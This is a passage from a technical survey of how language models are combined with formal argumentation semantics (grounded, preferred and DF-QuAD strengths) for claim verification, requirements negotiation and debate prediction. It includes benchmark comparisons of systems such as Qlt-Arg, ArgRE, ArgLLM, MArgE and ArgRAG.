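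The search returned five passages. One was a CNET headline that described a burn. Another, from the body of the same report, gave the vomiting as the cause, as did a correction published by TIME. Given only the five passages, DeepSeek answered yes.

Jev gave the body of the CNET report a score of 0.62 and the headline 0.40, so the body attacked the headline. The graph had six attacks in total. Its grounded extension contained three passages, including the CNET body and the TIME correction, and excluded the headline. Given the scores and this extension, DeepSeek answered no.

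A ranking of publishers would miss this conflict, since the headline and the body have the same publisher. But it is unclear what the score measures. Jev may have given the body a higher score because a headline can be less reliable than the article under it, or because it had already judged the body to be right. In the second case, the arrow in the graph would restate Jev's verdict, and an auditor who asks why the body defeated the headline would find only the numbers 0.62 and 0.40.

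Two earlier systems also use an accepted set, the grounded extension, to guide a language model that makes the final judgment. ArgCheck, a 2026 fact-checking system, orders its evidence by priorities between sources, as Han and colleagues describe it, and otherwise reasons much like Qlt-Arg. LLM-ASPIC+, from 2025, extracts preferences between rules, so its attacks can come from the structure of the arguments, as in ASPIC+. A priority between sources is probably easier to contest than a score, because a critic can argue about a newspaper's reputation without knowing how a scoring model works. Han and colleagues did not include ArgCheck in their retrieval comparison, although it is the system most similar to their own.

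### How much the accepted set helped

Han and colleagues compared several ways of answering on three sets of questions. CONFACT concentrates on conflicting evidence. AVeriTeC tests claims against evidence from the web, and DeepFact-Bench tests the factual accuracy of AI research reports. The figures are percentages of correct answers with five and ten passages:

| | CONFACT, 5 | CONFACT, 10 | AVeriTeC, 5 | AVeriTeC, 10 | DeepFact, 5 | DeepFact, 10 |
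|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek without passages | 78.56 | 78.56 | 68.00 | 68.00 | 84.00 | 84.00 |
| DeepSeek with passages | 76.92 | 78.23 | 76.50 | 78.00 | 84.42 | 83.00 |
| Jev with passages | 75.94 | 76.27 | 79.50 | 80.00 | 86.50 | 86.00 |
| Qlt-Arg on every question | 79.05 | 80.33 | 75.88 | 77.89 | 81.00 | 82.00 |
| Qlt-Arg with a filter | 77.09 | 78.40 | 78.00 | 80.50 | 87.50 | 84.00 |

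When Qlt-Arg was used on every question, it beat plain retrieval (DeepSeek with the same passages) on CONFACT but lost to it on the other two datasets. Han and colleagues then added a filter that uses Qlt-Arg if the grounded extension leaves out at least one passage, and plain retrieval otherwise. With the filter, Qlt-Arg beat plain retrieval in all six settings.

The margins are small, though. The percentages fit test sets of about 610 questions for CONFACT and 200 for each of the others, so each of the six gains would be between one and seven questions. On CONFACT, the gain is a single question, and DeepSeek did slightly better with no passages. Jev also beat the filtered version in two of the six settings, just by reading the passages and choosing an answer.

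The filter was added because the grounded extension often contained every passage, which gave the final model no information about which passages to prefer. With ten passages, this happened for 73.11% of the CONFACT questions, 81.91% of the AVeriTeC questions and 93.50% of the DeepFact questions, either because the language model found no contradictions or because the scores were tied.

The filter also makes it possible to work out where Qlt-Arg's gains came from. The filtered version differs from plain retrieval only on questions where some passage lost, and the unfiltered version differs from the filtered one only where every passage was accepted. Subtracting the scores for ten passages gives the contribution of each group, in percentage points of overall accuracy:

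| | Questions with a rejected passage | Questions with every passage accepted |
|---|---|---|
| CONFACT | +0.17 | +1.93 |
| AVeriTeC | +2.50 | −2.61 |
| DeepFact | +1.00 | −2.00 |

On CONFACT, almost all the improvement over plain retrieval came from questions where the accepted set excluded nothing. On the other two datasets, the same extra information made the answers worse. The credibility scores may be responsible, since the final model receives them even when the accepted set excludes nothing. But the effects in the right-hand column are about as large as those in the left-hand column, so the left-hand effects can't safely be attributed to argumentation.

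Han and colleagues report a larger benefit over Jev where the accepted set excluded something, 8.54 points on CONFACT compared with 2.47 elsewhere. But Jev is a different model from the one that answers in Qlt-Arg. Compared with DeepSeek reading the same passages, the benefit was smaller where the accepted set excluded something.

They also removed parts of the final model's input, again on CONFACT with ten passages and without the filter:

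| The final model sees | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Scores and the accepted set | 80.33% |
| Scores only | 78.52% |
| The accepted set only | 76.72% |
| Neither | 78.23% |

The accepted set alone made answers worse, the scores alone made almost no difference, and the two together helped by about two points. These numbers fit Han and colleagues' conclusion that the final model should get both. A plausible reason is that a model told that a passage was rejected may also need to be told whether it was a rumor or a serious source. Still, the best row and the last differ by about a dozen questions, and most of the gain came from questions on which every passage was accepted. Repeating the experiment on a larger set, restricted to questions with at least one rejected passage, would be a much better test of whether the computation helps.

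### When the final model can ignore the result

In step 5, the language model can ignore the accepted set. It also reads the rejected passages, so it could have answered yes to the pepper question based on the headline. The record of the earlier steps would be the same either way, so an auditor could recompute the grounded extension, find it correct, and still not know why the answer was yes.

To catch such cases by checking whether the answer follows from the accepted passages, an auditor would need another model to read the passages and decide, and would have to trust that model as well. The semantics can't determine which answer follows, because the graph in Qlt-Arg contains only passages, with no argument for "yes" or "no". A more direct test is to change the accepted set, keep everything else the same and ask the final model again. If the answer stays the same whichever passages are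 accepted, the accepted set probably isn't guiding it.

A designer who cares mainly about accuracy may reasonably let the model override the graph. A single false contradiction in the graph can cause a good passage to be rejected, and a model that reads every passage can detect the mistake. Forcing the model to follow a bad graph would only make the record tidier. For an audit, the system should at least require the model to name any rejected passage it relied on, so that readers can see where it departed from the graph.

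*Beyond Natural Language* (2026) takes the stricter approach. It describes a language in which AI agents state scientific claims, and a program reports the status of each claim directly from the grounded labelling. No model interprets the result. The program first finds every complete argument whose conclusion is the claim and then applies four rules in order:

- If there is no such argument, the claim is a gap.
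- If at least one is accepted, the claim is justified.
- If none is accepted but at least one is undecided, the claim is contested.
- If all are rejected, the claim is defeated.

Without (d), the claim that the bridge opened in 1937 would be justified and the claim that it opened in 1932 would be defeated. Adding (d) makes both contested. The claim that it opened in the 1930s would also be contested, because the arguments for it depend on (a) and (b). A claim about the bridge's height would be a gap. These labels distinguish a defeated claim from one that nobody argued for, which a list of accepted arguments doesn't do.

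*Beyond Natural Language* uses grounded semantics for its default report because preferred semantics can give several extensions and stable semantics may give none.

### Attacks that follow from the form of a dialogue

In *ArgRE*, the system that negotiates software requirements, most attacks don't depend on a judgment about whether two texts conflict. Five agents each look after one concern, such as safety, efficiency or energy use. They propose requirements, criticize one another's proposals in pairs, and revise them over at most three rounds. A language model then sorts the contributions into proposals, critiques and refinements, and three rules supply the arrows:

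- A critique attacks the proposal that it rejects.
- A refinement attacks the earlier proposal that it replaces.
- A refinement attacks the critique that it resolves.

The main example concerns the software with which a self-driving car combines data from its sensors. The exchange goes roughly as follows:

1. Safety proposes a limit of 500 milliseconds, to leave time for a double check.
2. Efficiency objects that the car plans its movements every 30 milliseconds.
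3. Safety suggests a fast check within 30 milliseconds and a thorough one within 500 when something looks wrong.
4. Efficiency objects that the thorough check must run in the background, that the fast one must succeed 99% of the time, and that the car needs a fallback.
5. Safety revises the design to meet these conditions.
6. Efficiency accepts the revised design.

The attacks are 2 on 1, 3 on 1, 3 on 2, 4 on 3, 5 on 3, 5 on 4, and 6 on 2. The last rests on a judgment about meaning, since none of the three rules covers it. Nothing attacks 5 or 6, so the grounded procedure accepts them and rejects 2, 3 and 4. It also accepts proposal 1, because both of its attackers have been rejected. The accepted set therefore contains both the original limit of 500 milliseconds and the design that replaced it.

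The paper is inconsistent about which arguments are accepted. A caption lists only 5 and 6, while the worked solution lists 1, 5 and 6. Readers can work through the seven arrows by hand and confirm that the worked solution is right, a small example of how a recomputable record lets people resolve discrepancies.

*ArgRE* defends the result by treating proposal 1 as a statement of the original intent, which a later stage merges into proposal 5. But the return of proposal 1 looks more like a flaw in the rules. A refinement attacks only the version just before it, so a second refinement removes the first and restores the version that the first had replaced. Horty found the same problem with reinstatement in the case of the Microsoft employees, and the remedy is again to add an arrow. If every refinement attacked all earlier versions, 5 would attack 1 and the accepted set would be {5, 6}.

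The researchers inspected 20 pairs of arguments from the car example and found no false attacks among those the rules had produced. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. The inspection also tested only whether the attacks fit the rules, and a rule can produce only correct attacks and still miss one, as happened here.

### Five cases, and what happened when cycles appeared

The researchers tested *ArgRE* on five projects: the self-driving car, a cash machine, a library system, an attendance system and a bookkeeping system. They ran each version three times with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. On average, a graph had 20.4 arguments, of which 12.4 were accepted, and 9.2 attacks.

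About 85% of the attacks were critiques of proposals. Only about 6%, or roughly one for every two graphs, were refinements that answered a critique. The semantics therefore seldom had much defense to compute, and in most of these graphs the procedure mainly kept arguments that nobody had criticized.

In the default setup, no graph contained a cycle, because later contributions in the pairwise dialogue attack earlier ones. Grounded and preferred semantics therefore accepted the same arguments in every run.

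Conflicts between requirements from different pairs of agents are harder to find, because those requirements never appeared in the same dialogue. A language model looks for these conflicts, and the system adds an attack only if the model's confidence reaches 0.85. In the main experiments it added none. Lowering the threshold to 0.50 added 18 attacks in the car project and 9 in the bookkeeping project. Some of those may have been false alarms, but if even a few were real, the default graphs accepted requirements that can't be met together, and no choice of semantics could have prevented it.

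To produce cycles, the researchers added a round in which agents from different pairs criticize each other's requirements when both need the same limited resource, such as computing time. The two critiques become attacks in both directions. About a quarter of the arguments were then part of a cycle, and the two semantics came apart:

| | No cycles | Cycles, grounded | Cycles, preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
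| Arguments accepted | 12.4 | 9.6 | 13.4 |
| Compliance | 84.7% | 78.3% | 86.2% |

Compliance here is the share of clauses in the relevant safety or security standard that a language model judges to be satisfied by at least one accepted requirement. Every preferred extension contains the grounded extension, and adding requirements cannot reduce the number of clauses covered, provided that the judge is consistent. Preferred semantics therefore had to score at least as well whether or not the extra requirements were good ones, so the last row is not evidence in its favor. Compliance does not fall when an extra requirement makes the system too slow or drains the battery.

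The rule for choosing among several preferred extensions strengthens this effect. Each concern has a weight, and the system chooses the extension with the largest total weight. In four of the five projects all the weights were equal, so the system chose the extension with the most arguments.

In the car project, the new round exposed a conflict between the fast check, which the efficiency agent supported, and a limit on power consumption. Grounded semantics accepted neither and flagged the gap for a person to review. Preferred semantics kept the fast check and put off the power limit. *ArgRE* attributes this to an order of priority that puts efficiency before energy use. But the weights it reports for the project are 0.3 for safety and 0.175 for each of the other concerns, which gives efficiency no advantage over energy use. An auditor would need to find out where the order of priority came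 from.

The grounded result is the better record in this case, since it shows that a choice remains.

### Traces, and the people who rated them

*ArgRE* also measures the share of accepted requirements that have a complete trace, which runs from the accepted argument back through every critique and refinement to the original proposal. The average was 40.9%, so an auditor could not follow the whole chain for most requirements. The share ranged from 19.0% in the car project to 71.9% in the bookkeeping project, which had the fewest attacks and therefore the least to trace.

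Three independent raters scored the justification for each requirement from 1 to 5. Across 21 requirements from three of the projects, *ArgRE* averaged 4.32, and a version that merged the proposals without an argument graph averaged 3.07. The raters did not know which method was new, but they saw the graph and the traces for *ArgRE* and only the final list of requirements for the other version. The result shows that people prefer some justification to none, but it does not show whether a short written summary would have scored just as well.

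The raters also agreed only weakly with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). *ArgRE* does not give their professions, and it recommends repeating the evaluation with experts in each field.

The version without a graph scored higher on compliance (98.2% against 84.7%). *ArgRE* attributes most of the gap to proposals that a later refinement replaced. If the old proposal satisfied a clause and the new one does not restate it, the clause no longer counts as covered.

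### Repairing an explanation

Xiao and Li (2026), in *ARGUS*, start from the explanation that a model gives for its own answer and turn it into an argument graph. When new evidence changes the status of the main argument, their system looks for the cheapest set of edits to the graph that restores the status the user wants. The associated decision problem is in P under grounded semantics and NP-complete under preferred semantics. On two public test sets, HotpotQA and FEVER, the system improved on the best earlier argumentation method by 10.3% in faithfulness and 14.5% in contestability. These are relative gains, so a score of 0.60 that rose by 10.3% would reach about 0.66. (In another paper called *ARGUS*, Caputo, Greco and La Cava (2026) present an unrelated tool that extracts arguments from text and passes the graph to a solver.)

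A repair of this kind takes the desired status as an input, so the record should keep the original graph next to the repaired one, with a reason for each edit. In the bridge dispute, (d) leaves 1937 undecided, and deleting (d)'s attack on (c) is enough to make 1937 accepted again. That edit is small, but it is justified only if (d) fails as an objection.

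## Experiments in which arguments carry numerical strengths

In Dung's graphs, a single unanswered attack is enough to reject an argument, however weak the attack is. This works badly when a language model supplies the objections, because it can generate an objection to almost any claim. If a system prompts a model for one reason for a claim and one reason against it, every semantics described so far rejects the claim. Adding an objection to each reason makes every semantics accept it.

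Most systems that combine language models with argumentation avoid this by giving arguments numerical strengths. Four of the six earlier systems that Han and colleagues place in their general workflow do so. The rule that computes the strengths is called a gradual semantics. These systems also record supports, which are arrows from an argument to a claim it gives reason to believe. Supports suit the usual task of deciding whether one claim is true by weighing the reasons on both sides.

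### Calculating a strength

Each argument starts with a base score between 0 and 1, meant to measure how good the argument is before any replies. Alfano and colleagues describe the usual calculation as combining the strengths of an argument's attackers and supporters, then using the result to adjust the base score. *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (2026) counts several well-known semantics among those that work this way, including DF-QuAD, which most of the experiments with language models use.

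Let a₁, ..., aₙ be the strengths of an argument's attackers and s₁, ..., sₘ those of its supporters. DF-QuAD first computes:

- A = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)...(1 − aₙ), or 0 if there are no attackers
- S = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)...(1 − sₘ), or 0 if there are no supporters

An argument with base score b then has this strength:

- b + (1 − b)(S − A) if S is at least as large as A
- b − b(A − S) if A is larger

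A claim with a base score of 0.5, one supporter at 0.8 and one attacker at 0.6 has a strength of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. If the attacker's score rises to 0.9, the claim's strength falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45. A system that calls a claim true when its strength is above 0.5 would change its verdict from true to false.

In the bridge case, the claim that the bridge opened in 1937 again starts at 0.5. The plaque (b) supports it and the newspaper (a) attacks it, while (c) attacks (a) and (d) attacks (c). If (a) and (b) have base scores of 0.7, (c) has 0.6 and (d) has 0.5, then (d) reduces (c) to 0.3, and (c) reduces (a) to 0.49. The claim ends at 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.49), or about 0.61. Without (d), it would end at 0.71. Under grounded semantics, (d) leaves the year undecided, but here it only weakens the case for 1937, so a mapmaker who has to print a year tomorrow can still choose one.

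Repeating an argument also increases its effect in DF-QuAD. A supporter at 0.8 and an attacker at 0.3 leave the claim at 0.75. If the system treats five paraphrases of that attacker as separate arguments, their combined strength A rises to 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83, and the claim falls to 0.48. In Dung's graphs, adding copies with the same attackers and targets doesn't change whether the claim is accepted.

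Other semantics can give different verdicts. Quadratic energy, for example, adds strengths instead of multiplying them. If b is the claim's starting strength, E is the supporters' total strength minus the attackers' total, and h(x) is x²/(1 + x²) for positive x and 0 otherwise, the claim's final strength is b + (1 − b)h(E) − b·h(−E). With three supporters at 0.5, one attacker at 0.9 and a claim that starts at 0.5, DF-QuAD gives 0.49 and quadratic energy gives 0.63. An auditor therefore needs to know which semantics the system used.

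### ArgLLM

The best-known system of this kind is ArgLLM, from Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*. It works in four steps:

1. A language model writes one argument for the claim and one against it. In a deeper version, it then does the same for each of those two arguments.
2. The model states its confidence in each argument, and this becomes the base score. The claim either starts at 0.5 or gets a score from the model too.
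3. A program computes the strengths with DF-QuAD.
4. The system calls the claim true if its strength is above 0.5.

With only two arguments and a claim that starts at 0.5, the formula gives a verdict of true exactly when the supporting argument has the higher score. Quadratic energy would give the same verdict.

Freedman and colleagues tested ArgLLM on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. The sets cover common misconceptions, reasoning in several steps, and medical examination questions. These are the percentages of correct verdicts for two OpenAI models, with two arguments per claim:

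| | Misconceptions, GPT-4o mini | Multi-step, GPT-4o mini | Medical, GPT-4o mini | Medical, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking whether the claim is true | 78 | 77 | 74 | 85 |
| Asking for a confidence in the claim | 79 | 74 | 71 | 82 |
| ArgLLM, claim starts at 0.5 | 74 | 66 | 62 | 74 |
| ArgLLM, model scores the claim | 81 | 74 | 71 | 83 |

The model's confidence in the claim is nearly as accurate alone as with the two arguments added. Across all the models tested, adding them changed accuracy by between −4 and +4 percentage points. One reason is that a starting score far from 0.5 is hard to overturn. If a claim starts at 0.9, the attacking argument's strength has to exceed the supporting argument's by about 0.44 to bring the score down to 0.5, compared with about 0.17 if the claim starts at 0.6.

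Freedman and colleagues conclude that ArgLLM performs about as well as step-by-step reasoning and has the advantage that its verdict follows from arguments the user can inspect. That conclusion seems fair for most of the models they tested, which date from 2024 or slightly earlier, as long as the claim being judged gets its own score.

### What a user can change

Freedman and colleagues also prove what happens when someone contests a verdict. They call an argument "pro" if the path from it to the claim contains an even number of attacks, and "con" if the number is odd. In the bridge example, (b) and (c) are pro and (a) and (d) are con. DF-QuAD has two properties:

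- Raising the base score of a pro argument never lowers the claim's strength, and raising that of a con argument never raises it.
- Adding a pro argument never lowers the claim's strength, and adding a con argument never raises it.

In one example, ArgLLM wrongly labels a claim false. A user notices a fallacy in the attacking argument and lowers that argument's score from 0.9 to 0.5, which changes the verdict to "true". A user who made the same complaint to a chatbot might also get a new answer, but couldn't be sure that the complaint caused the change.

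The properties allow a change to have no effect. If one attacker has a strength of 1, A stays at 1 even if the other attackers' strengths are lowered. Quadratic energy satisfies stricter versions of the properties that largely avoid this. The proof also covers only trees, in which every argument has one path to the claim. In other graphs, one argument can count both for and against the claim, so raising its score could move the result either way.

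The guarantee covers the direction of the change but not whether the change is correct, so lowering the score of a sound argument can just as easily produce a false verdict.

### Merging the arguments of several models

*MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to conflicts between models. Three small models each write up to three arguments about a claim and may add up to three replies to each argument. The system merges the three resulting argument trees into one, and GPT-4o mini rates every argument with one of seven labels, which the system converts to numbers. DF-QuAD then computes the verdict.

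The tests used the same three kinds of claims. These are the percentages of correct verdicts without replies to the arguments:

| | Misconceptions | Multi-step | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the three models | 72.4 | 64.2 | 57.0 |
| Majority vote of three ArgLLMs, claim starts at 0.5 | 68.3 | 66.1 | 56.8 |
| MArgE, claim starts at 0.5 | 71.5 | 69.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4o mini alone | 80.2 | 79.4 | 76.0 |
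| Majority vote of three ArgLLMs, GPT-4o mini scores the claim | 82.3 | 78.2 | 68.2 |
| MArgE, GPT-4o mini scores the claim | 83.7 | 79.7 | 71.5 |

Merging the trees did better than running three ArgLLMs separately and counting their verdicts. MArgE's advantage over a plain vote is less clear, because it gained 5.3 points on multi-step claims but lost 0.9 on misconceptions when the claim started at 0.5. The largest gain, 13.3 points on average, came from letting GPT-4o mini score the claim itself. On medical claims, GPT-4o mini did better without the small models' arguments.

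Ng and colleagues also compared MArgE with debates in which one small model defended the correct answer, another opposed it, and GPT-4o mini judged. They tried four arrangements of the roles for each pair of models. MArgE scored between 2.6 points lower and 8.4 points higher than the best arrangement. This comparison favors debate, because a user who doesn't know the correct answer can't arrange for the better debater to defend it, and the roles heavily affected the result. When Llama and Phi debated misconceptions, accuracy ranged from 59.4% to 84.2% depending on the arrangement.

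All four models date from 2024, so the experiment says little about how the method would compare with current models answering directly.

Ng and colleagues tried merging arguments in two ways, either keeping every argument or combining similar ones. Keeping every argument was about 0.8 points more accurate on average. An argument that three models produce may deserve extra weight, but if the models share a mistake, DF-QuAD will count that mistake three times.

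In *Retrieval- and Argumentation-Enhanced Multi-Agent LLMs for Judgmental Forecasting*, Gorur, Rago and Toni (2026) had AI agents argue about future events, using questions from two forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open and Metaculus. Some agents could read news articles. When two agents gave similar arguments on the same side of the same point, the system always merged them and took either the average or the maximum of their scores.

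Combining agents had mixed results. On Good Judgment Open, an agent based on Gemma was right 57% of the time and one based on Llama 3 was right 75% of the time. Together they reached 76% when the system averaged their scores and 78% when it took the maximum. But with a further layer of arguments and a starting score of 0.5 for the claim, Mixtral scored 56% alone and Llama 3 scored 63%, while averaging their scores gave 43%. Averaging usually worked better than taking the maximum. Combinations of three agents often helped, though they did not always beat their best member.

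Averaging agents' scores can hide their disagreement. If one agent scores an argument at 0.2 and another at 0.7, the merged graph gives it 0.45, the same as if both had chosen 0.45, so an auditor would need both original scores. The merging method also assumes that no argument attacks a claim in one agent's graph and supports it in another's, so it leaves out the kind of disagreement that an incomplete argument graph could record.

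### Retrieved passages as arguments

*ArgRAG* (Zhu, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) uses retrieved passages as arguments instead of arguments that a model generates. A model labels each passage as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant, then identifies which relevant passages support or contradict each other. The claim and every passage start with a strength of 0.5, and the quadratic energy semantics determines their final strengths. If all the passages are irrelevant, the system prompts the model about the claim directly.

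When the system uses only the arrows from passages to the claim, its verdict is a majority vote of the passages, with ties counting as true. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, adding arrows between passages made the verdicts more accurate but also more sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

A user can contest the starting scores. In one example with two supporting passages and one contradicting passage, the system accepts the claim. The user decides that one supporting study is poor and the contradicting one is good, and changes their scores to 0.1 and 0.9 respectively. The claim's strength drops to 0.46, so the system now rejects it.

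The evidence on accuracy conflicts. Zhu and colleagues tested ArgRAG on health claims (PubHealth) and political claims (RAGuard), and Han and colleagues later tested it on three other datasets with a newer model. The percentages of correct answers with ten passages were:

| | Model | No passages | Plain retrieval | ArgRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubHealth | GPT-4.1 mini | 83.8 | 67.0 | 89.8 |
| RAGuard | GPT-4.1 mini | 72.5 | 71.6 | 80.4 |
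| CONFACT | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.6 | 78.2 | 68.7 |
| AVeriTeC | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.0 | 78.0 | 62.3 |
| DeepFact-Bench | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 84.0 | 83.0 | 79.5 |

In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the passages (from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and from Reddit) made the model's own answers worse, but ArgRAG used them to produce better answers than the model gave without them. On AVeriTeC, the passages improved the newer model's answers by ten points, but replacing its judgment with ArgRAG's calculation lowered the score by more than ten points. ArgRAG may help most when passages easily mislead a model. However, both the datasets and the models differ, so the table can't show which explains the different results.

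### Predicting who won a debate

Han and colleagues also developed a numerical method, Qnt-Arg. Their Qlt-Arg method, described earlier, uses accepted sets instead. In November 2026, they compared Qnt-Arg with ArgLLM and direct answers on 2,186 cases from six collections of debates. The tasks included predicting whether a reply changed someone's mind on a discussion site, which side gained more audience support, and whether the petitioner won a US Supreme Court case.

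Qnt-Arg differs from ArgLLM in three ways:

- For each speaker in the debate, a model writes an argument from that speaker's point of view. ArgLLM writes its own arguments for and against the outcome.
- The model scores an argument separately from its relation to the point it supports or attacks. An argument with a strength of 0.8 and a relation score of 0.5 then counts as 0.4.
- The proposed outcome starts at the probability that another model, Perplexity Decider, gives it after reading the debate.

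DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote and scored the arguments. With replies to the arguments included, the results were:

| | Correct |
|---|---|
| ArgLLM | 64.64% |
| DeepSeek answering directly | 74.38% |
| Majority vote of five DeepSeek answers | 76.44% |
| Perplexity Decider answering directly | 76.99% |
| Qnt-Arg, outcome starts at 0.5 | 74.75% |
| Qnt-Arg, outcome starts at DeepSeek's own estimate | 75.30% |
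| Qnt-Arg, outcome starts at Perplexity Decider's estimate | 78.41% |

ArgLLM did about ten points worse than asking the same model directly. Qnt-Arg did four points better, but nearly all of that advantage depended on the estimate from Perplexity Decider. When the outcome started at 0.5, Qnt-Arg was only 0.37 points ahead of DeepSeek's direct answers and behind the majority vote.

The fairest baseline for the full version is Perplexity Decider alone, which answered 76.99% of cases correctly. The arguments raised accuracy by 1.42 percentage points, or about 31 cases. They helped mainly when Perplexity Decider was unsure. Where its confidence was at least 80%, the arguments corrected 25 mistakes and introduced 33.

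Qnt-Arg still beat ArgLLM without the borrowed estimate. When the outcome started at 0.5 and each argument and its relation shared a single score, as in ArgLLM, Qnt-Arg was right 72.37% of the time. The remaining 7.7-point lead probably comes mostly from basing the arguments on what the speakers said.

Calculating the answer with DF-QuAD also seems to have helped. When Han and colleagues gave DeepSeek the same graph, with its scores and Perplexity Decider's estimate, and asked it for the answer, DeepSeek was right 75.07% of the time. DF-QuAD's accuracy was 3.3 percentage points higher with the same information.

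The margins can be narrow. In one example, the question was whether the side in favor of allowing performance-enhancing drugs in sport gained more support than its opponents, which it did. Perplexity Decider put the probability at 0.385, which pointed to the wrong answer, while Qnt-Arg correctly ended at 0.526. Without two replies that questioned the opponents' emotional anecdotes, Qnt-Arg would have ended at 0.492 and been wrong too. An auditor can identify those two replies as decisive, but the verdict also depends on the exact scores the model gave them.

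### What the scores measure

*Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (Zhou, Dejl and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways of scoring the arguments in ArgLLM. One asks the model for its confidence. The other three generate ten samples and measure how much they differ. Asking directly gave the most accurate verdicts in 25 of 36 combinations of model, dataset and settings, and was never significantly worse than the best method. Zhou and colleagues used three small models and ran each experiment once.

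The best of the four methods can still be unreliable. Zhou and colleagues also reported Brier scores, which treat each claim's final strength as a probability and average its squared distance from the truth (1 for true, 0 for false). Lower is better, and a system that always answered 0.5 would score 0.25. With directly requested scores, GPT-4o mini got between 0.135 and 0.170 on misconceptions, but Gemma 2 got between 0.297 and 0.353 on medical claims, which is worse than always answering 0.5.

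These tests evaluate the scores by whether they lead to the right verdict. But a model that is already biased toward a claim may give any argument for it a high score, and the verdict would then be the answer the model already favored, presented as the result of an argument. This is hard to detect because the scoring prompt combines whether the argument is correct and how well it supports or refutes the claim into one number.

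*ART* (Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that scores given to arguments in isolation may not be on the same scale. In addition to scoring the arguments, its system has a model compare each supporting argument with each attacking one, then adjusts the scores to reflect which arguments won. With Llama 3.3 70B, it reached 79.4% accuracy on the misconception claims, compared with 68.4% for ArgLLM. Asking the same model directly gave 81.6%, and step-by-step reasoning gave 83.6%. Direct questioning and step-by-step reasoning also beat both argumentation methods on the medical and multi-step claims.

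Researchers can also train a model to give better scores. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, did this with Qwen3-8B on claims that could be true, false or uncertain. A claim was classed as false if its final strength was at most 1/3, true if it was at least 2/3, and uncertain otherwise. Without training, the model's scores gave accuracies of 58.5% and 40.6% on two test sets, hardly better than the 55.5% and 40.5% from giving every argument 0.5. Training a separate scoring model raised accuracy to 67.7% and 46.0%.

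They also measured two properties that a good score should have. One is that paraphrases of an argument get similar scores. The untrained model's scores for paraphrases had a variance of 0.013, or a standard deviation of about 0.11. Training reduced the standard deviation to between 0.07 and 0.09.

The other property is that better arguments should get higher scores. On arguments written to decline in quality, the untrained model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.878 with the intended order (1 would be perfect). For the trained model with 67.7% accuracy, the correlation was only 0.709. Adding ranking and consistency to the training goals raised it to 0.921, but accuracy on the same test set fell to 58.4%. The scores that gave the most accurate verdicts were therefore not the best measure of argument quality, though readers would probably assume they measure it.

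Zhou and colleagues also warn that someone could design a scoring method to favor a chosen verdict. The record should therefore identify the model that produced the scores and include its prompt.

### Strengths compared with statuses

Both formats let an auditor recompute the result, and in a tree the arithmetic is easy to do by hand. A false attack does less damage when arguments have numerical strengths. If the labeller wrongly adds an attacker with a strength of 0.3 to a claim with a supporter at 0.8, the claim still ends at 0.75. In Dung's graphs, the same mistake could cause the claim to be rejected.

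But a strength near 0.5 can mean several things. A claim that starts at 0.5 stays there if it has no arguments, two weak opposing arguments at 0.1, or two strong opposing ones at 0.9. *Beyond Natural Language* would report the first case as a gap, and a dispute between two equally good arguments as contested. A system that turns 0.49 into "false" presents an almost even dispute as settled.

Contesting an argument also works differently, because a new objection needs a numerical strength, as it does with MaxSAT. A low strength may be enough to change the verdict. Suppose a claim starts at 0.5, with a supporting argument at 0.8 and an attacking argument at 0.9. Any objection to the attacking argument with a strength above about 0.11 changes the verdict from false to true. If the model that scored the original arguments also scores the objection, the critic still depends on that model's scoring.

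Han and colleagues tried both approaches on both of their tasks, and neither was consistently better. On the debates, Qlt-Arg was right 75.39% of the time, three percentage points less than Qnt-Arg. With ten retrieved passages from CONFACT, Qnt-Arg was right 69.51% of the time, almost eleven points less than Qlt-Arg. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the semantics, because in Qlt-Arg a language model makes the final decision.

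An auditor can partly compensate for unreliable scores by checking a range of them. In a tree, DF-QuAD's first contestability property means that this takes only two extra calculations, one with every pro score at the top of its range and every con score at the bottom, and one with the reverse. The claim that ended at 0.6 had a supporter at 0.8 and an attacker at 0.6. If each of those two scores can vary by up to 0.11 in either direction, the typical effect of a paraphrase in the untrained model, the claim's strength ranges from 0.49 to 0.71, so rewording the two arguments could change the verdict.

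## Studies of human readers and of systems in use

An argument graph can serve as a record only if people can read it. Readers may reject an argument that the semantics accepts, or see attacks that the graph doesn't contain. Researchers have tested for both, mostly with short invented disputes and without any AI.

### Whether people accept what the semantics accept

For *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010) approached 20 people in offices, shopping malls and other open spaces in Dubai. Each person read an argument, then the same argument with an objection, then both with a reply to the objection. In one set, the argument was that Mary does not limit her phone usage, so she has a large phone bill. The objection was that she has a speech disorder, so she does limit her usage. The reply was that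 she is a singer, so she has no speech disorder.

Participants rated the first argument's conclusion from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true). The average over six sets was 5.9 for the argument alone, 4.0 after the objection was added and 5.2 after the reply was added. People therefore reinstate arguments, but the reply restored only about 60% of the lost confidence. Grounded and preferred semantics both predict that the argument recovers completely.

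The replies may have been too weak. A separate group of 18 people rated the objections' conclusions at 5.1 on average without the reply and 4.1 with it, where 4 means equally likely to be true or false. Anyone who still thinks an objection might be true has good reason not to restore full confidence in the argument it attacks.

A gradual semantics allows partial recovery but may predict the wrong amount. If we convert these ratings to strengths between 0 and 1, DF-QuAD predicts a rating of about 2.6 after the objection and 3.4 after the reply, both well below what people gave. The comparison is rough, because different people rated the objections, and confidence in a conclusion is not quite the same as the strength of an argument.

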